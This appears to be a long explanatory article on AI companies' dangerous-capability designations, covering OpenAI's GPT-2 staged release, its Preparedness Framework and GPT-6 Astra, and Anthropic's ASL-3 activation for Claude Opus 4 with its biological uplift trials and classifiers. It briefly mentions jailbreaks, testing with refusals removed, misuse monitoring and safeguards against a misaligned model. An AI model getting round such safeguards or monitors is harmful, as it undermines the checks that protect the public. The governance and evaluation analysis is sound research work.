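# Dangerous-capability designations at AI model launches: caution and capability advertising

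## Capability thresholds and what a designation commits a company to

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes announce, when they release one, that it may be able to help someone cause mass harm and that they have added extra protections. In this announcement, called a dangerous-capability designation, the developer declares that the model has reached a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, or that it cannot show the model is below that level. The developer defines the level, called a capability threshold, in a previously published policy known as its safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI had publicly warned about a new model before either framework existed, when it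 introduced the text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and the next sentence says it is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A hospital's security officer would read this as a warning, since a model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance at each step. A software firm choosing between suppliers could read the same statements as a recommendation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) carried both messages, reporting the Critical designation under a headline about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

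A dangerous-capability designation can be read as caution or as advertising because of how companies define thresholds. Unlike a medicine's side effects, which are separate from its purpose, the dangerous capability is also a useful one. The skill that lets a model break into a browser also lets it find the hole for the browser's maker to patch. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) similarly says that the reasoning that speeds up drug discovery could help a person with little expertise recreate a biological threat. A company therefore cannot disclose that a model has crossed a threshold without also advertising it a little. The disclosure alone is poor evidence of motive, because a frightened developer and a boastful one could publish the same sentence.

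### How a company reaches a designation

OpenAI decides which capabilities to track well before any particular launch. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it tracks a capability only if it can trace a plausible path from that capability to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be immediate or irremediable and must not have been possible with older tools, such as those of 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria, but persuasion, which the earlier version covered, did not. For each area that qualified, OpenAI then specified what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous.

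Companies then test their models, though not every model gets the full set of tests. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, staff first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had examined in depth. A model qualified if its effective compute, which combines training computation with efficiency gains, had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold, and it can follow up with "deep dives" such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would look for ways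 around refusals.

Nobody can test the harm itself, so testers measure substitutes for it. They may ask the model written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model. OpenAI conceded in June 2025 that its biological assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Results also tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools.

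Employees then judge the results. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company that sells the model therefore sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Outside testers and experts may contribute findings, which the company considers along with other evidence.

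If a company concludes that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it has committed to putting safeguards in place before release. For a model at OpenAI's High level, staff write a report that lists the ways harm could occur, matches defences to each, and estimates the remaining risk. The defences may include training the model to resist jailbreaks (inputs crafted to get around its refusals), monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI warned that this could mean delaying a release or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". Other developers have made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists a recurring commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready.

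How firmly these commitments bind OpenAI is disputed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, calls the High standard "super vague", because "sufficiently" minimising a risk would be the right instruction at any level of danger. The objection has force because OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. A designation therefore commits the company more to a procedure than to a fixed set of measures, and readers have to check each launch to see what the company gave up.

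### Crossed, not ruled out, ruled out

A company can reach one of three verdicts on a capability threshold. It rules the threshold out when it concludes that the model clearly falls short, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4. It may instead find that it cannot rule the threshold out, and a designation on that ground is called precautionary. It declares the threshold crossed when it has positive evidence that the model has the capability. Astra went from the second verdict to the third in under four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) stated that the model met it.

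Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to show that a model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the stronger protections, and test again to make sure that the model did not need the next level of protection. Under that wording, uncertainty alone was enough to require the protections. When Anthropic announced the protections for Opus 4, it restated this rule but also described them as a proactive step under a policy that "allows us to err on the side of caution". If staff had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, the policy gave the company little choice about applying them.

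OpenAI's framework contains no such default. The Safety Advisory Group may find that a model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for more research. So when the company decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology, it was using its discretion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits to having no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.)

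A verdict of "cannot rule out" depends on how good the tests are as well as how capable the model is. Poor tests can leave real doubt about a mediocre model, and even a developer that doesn't want to exaggerate will be in doubt more often as its models outgrow its tests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A precautionary designation is therefore weaker evidence of a model's capability than a headline about it suggests.

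### The definitions behind the launches

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are grades of protection, not of models. ASL-2 was the baseline for everything the company had released before Opus 4. It covers training the model to refuse harmful requests, enforcing the usage policy, and security that can stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3's deployment half must hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and its security half must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against capable attackers other than states. Anthropic narrowed the security half on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered. It had previously excluded only those whom a state had compromised.

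OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, rate the model itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High as an ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented ones. The table gives the thresholds that matter most for launches from 2025 on. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

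| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic, May 2025) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| High, biological and chemical (OpenAI, April 2025) | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
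| High, cybersecurity (OpenAI, April 2025) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The same, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI, April 2025; unchanged for Astra) | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

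The last cell contains the most demanding promise in either document, and Astra was the first model to test it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Both companies have since changed their approach. Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) calls the result a "voluntary framework". The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July, replaces the CBRN pair with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 keeps the old test of help to people with basic training. A model reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19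 or worse. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for both, over a wider range of uses for CB-2. More demanding measures, such as security against most attacks by leading state hackers, are now in a separate column of recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Crossing a high threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to do less on its own than the 2025 text foresaw.

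OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would extend its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

### What the law requires

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, which included publishing results, and the companies still describe them as voluntary. OpenAI committed in 2025 to releasing its capability findings for major deployments, along with its safeguards when a model exceeded High, and Anthropic committed to publishing key materials. A company that did not disclose a crossed threshold would have broken its promise, even if it broke no law.

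California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which ought to restrain exaggeration as well as concealment. The law counts a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, far below OpenAI's own threshold. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, report mainly to the regulator and publish summaries only where doing so helps to address the risk. New York's RAISE Act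 will add its own publication and incident-reporting requirements from January 2027.

Neither set of duties requires a company to use the words High, Critical or ASL-3. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. For launches in 2026, the law explains why a risk assessment appears at all, which makes the assessment weaker evidence of advertising, but it does not explain why a designation appears in the opening lines of a launch post. Nor does it explain the designations of May and July 2025, which came before either set of duties applied.

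### What to ask of each case

A costly signal is an action that conveys information because it would be too expensive for someone to whom the message did not apply. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker about the same whether it is true or false. A dangerous-capability designation alone is close to cheap talk, while postponing a product or accepting a smaller market is closer to a costly signal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, an expense few firms would take on just for publicity. Later designations can cost less, however, because a company can reuse safeguards it built for an earlier launch.

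Four questions therefore apply to every launch from GPT-2 to Astra. What evidence did the developer have on the day? Direct demonstrations of an ability are stronger grounds for a designation than a failure to rule it out. Did the designation delay the release, use computing power, lose customers or irritate users, and would the company have accepted those consequences anyway? Did the company announce the danger in the headline, in a separate post, or deep in a system card that few buyers open? What did outside testing and the presence or absence of real misuse later show about the model? A year without known misuse may mean that the model was never dangerous or that the safeguards worked.

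## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 belongs with the later cases because the company described the model's strengths and dangers in a single post and withheld part of the system. Within a day, critics accused OpenAI of doing so for publicity. The warning was not strictly a dangerous-capability designation, because GPT-2 came before the safety frameworks and had no capability threshold to cross.

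### The announcement

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, and it could do some translation, summarising and question answering without specific training in any of them.

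OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a technical paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (originally reported as 117 million), about 8% of the full size.

OpenAI had much better evidence that the model was capable than that it was dangerous. GPT-2 had set records on several tests of next-word prediction, and OpenAI's post included hand-picked samples of its writing. The researchers admitted that a good sample took a few tries, that about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. As a proof of concept for misuse, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) on Amazon reviews, after which it could write a review to match a given star rating.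 OpenAI also listed misuses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It reported no uplift study, so nobody knew whether GPT-2 would make a propagandist more effective.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model. It withheld the weights to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems. It promised to return to the subject in six months but gave no date for a full release.

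OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory with no text generator on sale, so withholding GPT-2 cost it no revenue. It did risk its standing among researchers, who were used to sharing trained models, but the decision was only weak evidence that its caution was sincere.

### Who called it "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI did not use that phrase in the February announcement or in the posts that accompanied the three later releases. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quoted a version of it, "too dangerous to release to the public", from what she called an "overwrought headline", and gave OpenAI's milder wording alongside it. The misattribution has persisted. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compared GPT-2 with a model Anthropic had just restricted and quoted the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* reported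 that OpenAI had "initially declared it too dangerous to be released".

The headline presented a concern as a finding. OpenAI had written that people might use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and that withholding GPT-2 might be a mistake. Anyone who remembers only the headline will think the company looked foolish when it released the full model nine months later.

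OpenAI did influence the coverage, though, by giving a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that journalists had the full model before researchers did, and pointed to a resulting headline, "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It also objected, fairly, that OpenAI's February post gave a bullet-point list of risks with no rigorous assessment behind it.

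### Four releases in nine months

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 (Cornell) | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | GPT-2 could write fluent text and, after fine-tuning, product reviews to order |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many groups could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its articles nearly as credible as real ones |
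| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | The last step up in size added little credibility; no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI first described a "staged release" in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter version. It planned to release a family of models gradually, from small to large, and study the effects after each step. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated this as a revision of the February position, which fits the February post, since that post did not mention any later release. OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected researchers and published sample outputs from all four sizes so that others could build detectors.

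Four institutions became research partners. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. A person had selected the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", and in the same post it released the 774-million-parameter model. Its reasons were that it had found no malicious use so far and had seen several useful applications, including code completion and grammar correction.

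The Cornell pair then ran a larger test, generating articles automatically without hand-picking them. Readers rated the articles for clarity, accuracy and believability, and the pair combined these ratings into the scores in the table. Moving from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, but doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI said in November that this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. Anyone who wanted to produce fake articles could already download the 774-million version, so the only harm from releasing the largest one was whatever it added beyond what the smaller one already allowed.

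OpenAI's full report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), explained why the scores were so close. Larger models made fewer factual errors, but readers tended to excuse errors in a story they found plausible.

If a developer compares each model only with the one it released last, small gains can add up to a large one without any single step looking risky. The full version scored 0.84 higher than the May model. The average may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Kreps and McCain found that the largest model's advantage lay mostly in its best outputs, and a propagandist who selects articles by hand would use only those. But in their earlier test with hand-picked articles, the two largest models scored about the same.

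Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. They had no direct measure of ideology, so they checked which distinctive words each model used and whether its outputs clustered by topic. The models quickly picked up the themes of each ideology and could produce consistent propaganda. This was the strongest evidence of danger in the staged release. It showed that people with some technical skill could misuse the model, but not that extremists wanted to use it or would have persuaded more people with it.

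Detection gave limited reassurance. OpenAI built a classifier that identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but the test set was half human and half machine writing, unlike the mix on real platforms. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from a machine and the classifier erred 5% of the time in each direction, it would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and it conceded in November that 95% was too low for the classifier to work alone.

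OpenAI's staff also watched forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but most understood little about machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone had built anything. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, and it had faded by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had therefore drawn some of the interest in misuse. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It had little chance of observing what a government or a sophisticated criminal group might do in private.

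### The charge of hype

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that most language researchers who responded were hostile. They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to attract media attention.

The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special was right about its design but not about its performance. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* and pointed out that the researchers' real complaint was about novelty, since GPT-2 was an existing design with more data and computing power. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best system and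 about 1 to 2 for humans (lower is better). Howard added that progress often depends on someone showing that a thing can be done, and that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed.

In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, described the theory that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity. According to this theory, news outlets give more space to research they can present as dangerous, and the coverage would bring OpenAI public recognition, make its safety work look more valuable and probably increase donations. Lowe granted that OpenAI cared about its public image and had courted journalists. Asked how outsiders could know that money and influence were not the main motive, he answered, "we don't". He believed the company because he knew many of the people involved, which is some evidence, though outsiders cannot check it.

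Lowe also argued that the questions OpenAI had raised deserved an answer even if greed had prompted them. That is true, but it doesn't settle OpenAI's motive. The company's conduct is slightly better evidence. It published hundreds of unselected samples, reported how many attempts each showcase sample had taken, and spent months negotiating access for outside researchers. A company interested only in headlines could have skipped these steps, but taking them would also have been a sensible way to look serious.

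Reactions in policy circles were largely positive, according to a researcher looking back on 2019 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Many there valued an early attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if this model was "not especially risky". Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own text generator, Grover, applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

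Etzioni separated the decision to hold a model back from the decision about how loudly to announce it. This distinction is useful for all the later cases because a company can get one decision right and the other wrong. OpenAI could have shared GPT-2 with academics from the first day, as EFF proposed, and started the same discussion with fewer apocalyptic headlines.

### How much time withholding bought

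Howard estimated the cost of rebuilding GPT-2. Its predecessor had taken one month on 8 graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. At Amazon's spot prices that came to about $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to rebuild the model.

Howard thought the extra time to prepare was worth having. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and he was reluctant to accept a lower standard in AI. But he saw that the delay would hinder the wrong people, because a foreign power trying to sway an election could easily find $100,000 and the small groups that might build defences could not. On whether OpenAI should have released the model, he concluded, "Frankly, I don't know."

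His time estimate held up fairly well. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, but he changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and other researchers. In an *Addendum*, he judged his version imperfect but thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model similar to the full GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. By then the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

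Withholding the model therefore kept a model of this kind from the general public for about six months, and from capable laboratories for less. Even that delay depended partly on other people's restraint. Leahy could have ended it sooner, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also chose not to release its larger versions. OpenAI's announcement probably encouraged some of this caution, but that effect would last only until one group decided to publish.

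Cohen argued that withholding had slowed work on defences more than it had slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own text. But OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a different kind of language model, which did better than a GPT-2 of equal capacity. Detectors did need the larger models' writing to train on, but OpenAI had published samples in May. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was valuable as a precedent but had otherwise achieved little, because the work was so easy to copy.

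### Hindsight

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power because it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects gradual progress and prefers to release each system and learn from how people use it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this approach "one of our best decisions ever" in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a retrospective that does not mention GPT-2.

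Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected the company's account. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote that the decision had not assumed a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one was the same approach OpenAI now recommends. The documents from 2019 mostly support him. The February post cited the risks of spam, phishing and fake news, and made no claim about sudden leaps. But the plan to release the model in steps dates only from May. And Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that August that the field would need "historical examples" of handling high-stakes research before it built general AI, which suggests that OpenAI saw the GPT-2 release as practice.

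Brundage was more worried about what the new account would permit. He thought OpenAI was treating safety concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, told Fortune that the 2025 post felt like "marketing" and "a way to hype AGI". Researchers had also called OpenAI's caution hype in 2019, so the accusation can't establish what motivated either that caution or the company's retreat from it.

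Clark, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic with others who wrote the GPT-2 post, has also had second thoughts. In a 2024 essay summarised by the software developer Simon Willison, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

None of this settles whether the fears were wrong. The absence of misuse from February to November proves little, since few people had the full model. The period after November is a better test, because anyone could download the weights and OpenAI could no longer stop them, and no known disaster followed. Solaiman and colleagues had already conceded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought", so by OpenAI's own later estimate, its February forecast was too pessimistic on that point.

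That conclusion has two limits. Machine-written text is hard to recognise, so outsiders might be unable to trace a competent campaign to GPT-2. OpenAI was also describing a danger from large language models in general, and GPT-2 was an early and unreliable example. After two years of selling access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI reported that people did misuse such models, though often "in different forms than we feared most".

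The decision also has to be judged on what OpenAI knew in February 2019. Its model wrote better than any before it, but OpenAI had no measure of how much that would help a propagandist and no idea how soon others would catch up. It could end a delay at any time but could never recall published weights. A wait of a few months was therefore reasonable even if serious harm was unlikely, and the lack of harm afterwards does not make it a mistake. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the related point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it would be dangerous to conclude that OpenAI had "looked silly" without working out exactly why the decision was wrong. OpenAI's case was weaker on the evidence it published in February, and it took six months and the help of outside partners before it began to supply better evidence.

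## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at its first developer conference, in San Francisco. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, a standard of deployment and security protections that it had never before applied to a model. Some of Anthropic's founders had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 post in 2019. OpenAI had published hardly any evidence of danger then, whereas Anthropic had a threshold written in advance and test results to compare with it when it made its own dangerous-capability designation.

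In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4" and was applying the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action". It did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which concerns help to people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out those risks for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and did so again for Sonnet 4. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next standard up.

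### A decision made before the results

Anthropic had chosen the protections before it knew how Opus 4 would perform. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 had already improved on stand-in tests for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and expected to spend a long time correcting them in use.

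If Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 for almost any successor to Sonnet 3.7, the activation is weaker evidence about Opus 4 than if a test result had forced it. Test results did partly determine which models got ASL-3, though, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare early. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the commitment in force at the time. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Claude was earning more than $2 billion in annualised revenue, Billy Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME exclusive. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him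 while the company was finishing the safeguards. Anthropic argues that the policy is supposed to work this way, because the prospect of a blocked launch gives the company an economic reason to build protections in time. The lack of any reported delay to Opus 4 is poor evidence that the designation was insincere, because a company that prepared in advance would have launched on time whatever its motives.

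### The planning trial

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude, including its extended-thinking and research modes, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

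The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to get an uplift multiple of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The multiple for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged that a multiple of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that a multiple of 2.8 or less would mean an acceptable level of risk.

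Opus 4's result was therefore on the acceptable side of Anthropic's own threshold, but the company called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Anthropic could have used the result to avoid expensive protections and did not. This shows only that it was not trying to avoid the designation, since a developer that wanted the label for publicity would have made the same choice.

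The trial was also too small to reliably distinguish a multiple of 2.5 from 2.8, or even from 5. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. By a crude calculation, the multiple would be about 1.3 if the control score were 13 points higher and the Opus 4 score 13 points lower, and above 6 if the errors ran the other way.

No model could have reached the upper mark of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score from the assisted group would have been only 4 times that. Anthropic also set an alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the trial could help to clear a model but could not show that one had crossed the threshold.

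Above all, the trial was done only on paper. Participants did not have to obtain materials, grow anything or recover from a failed experiment, and every one of them still made critical failures. Anthropic wrote that text-based trials are much weaker stand-ins for real situations, which also depend on practical know-how, access to materials and persistence. It was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and its estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. The trial may have understated the danger in one respect, because a determined group would have far longer than two days with the model.

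### The other biological tests

Anthropic ran several other tests, and they did not all point the same way.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift multiple | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virus acquisition, task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 indicates ASL-3 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virus acquisition, task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
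| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | A viable design that gets past several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | Not met | Not met |

The virus acquisition tasks gave the strongest support for the designation. In these tasks the model took many steps with software tools to design the workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a dangerous virus. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of them, although Anthropic counted the best of five attempts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but found that Opus 4 made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

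Other results were less alarming. On the knowledge questions, which specialists graded by hand, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, and Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. The image-based test no longer distinguished between models, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the average expert. The tests for ASL-4, which measured whether a model could help experts develop new threats, showed little improvement. A specialist who tested Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as an earlier version of Sonnet 3.7.

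Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 more leniently than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's scores on both virus tasks fell between the two bars, where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. The company cleared it because of its lower uplift and the red-teamers' reports, noting that it scored below the upper bar. But under the policy, staff were supposed to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and scoring below the upper bar does not show that. Sonnet 4 was also the cheaper model and the one free users received, so putting it under ASL-3 would probably have meant filtering much more traffic.

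The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but nearly all the published evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluated the nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

### What Anthropic switched on

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what a user types and what Claude writes back, and block the exchange if it is in a forbidden category. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. In the system card's tests, Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests without the classifiers and 98.76% with them. The overall gain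 was small because the classifiers cover only one subject. When Anthropic re-ran the biology prompts with the classifiers on, they blocked every harmful answer.

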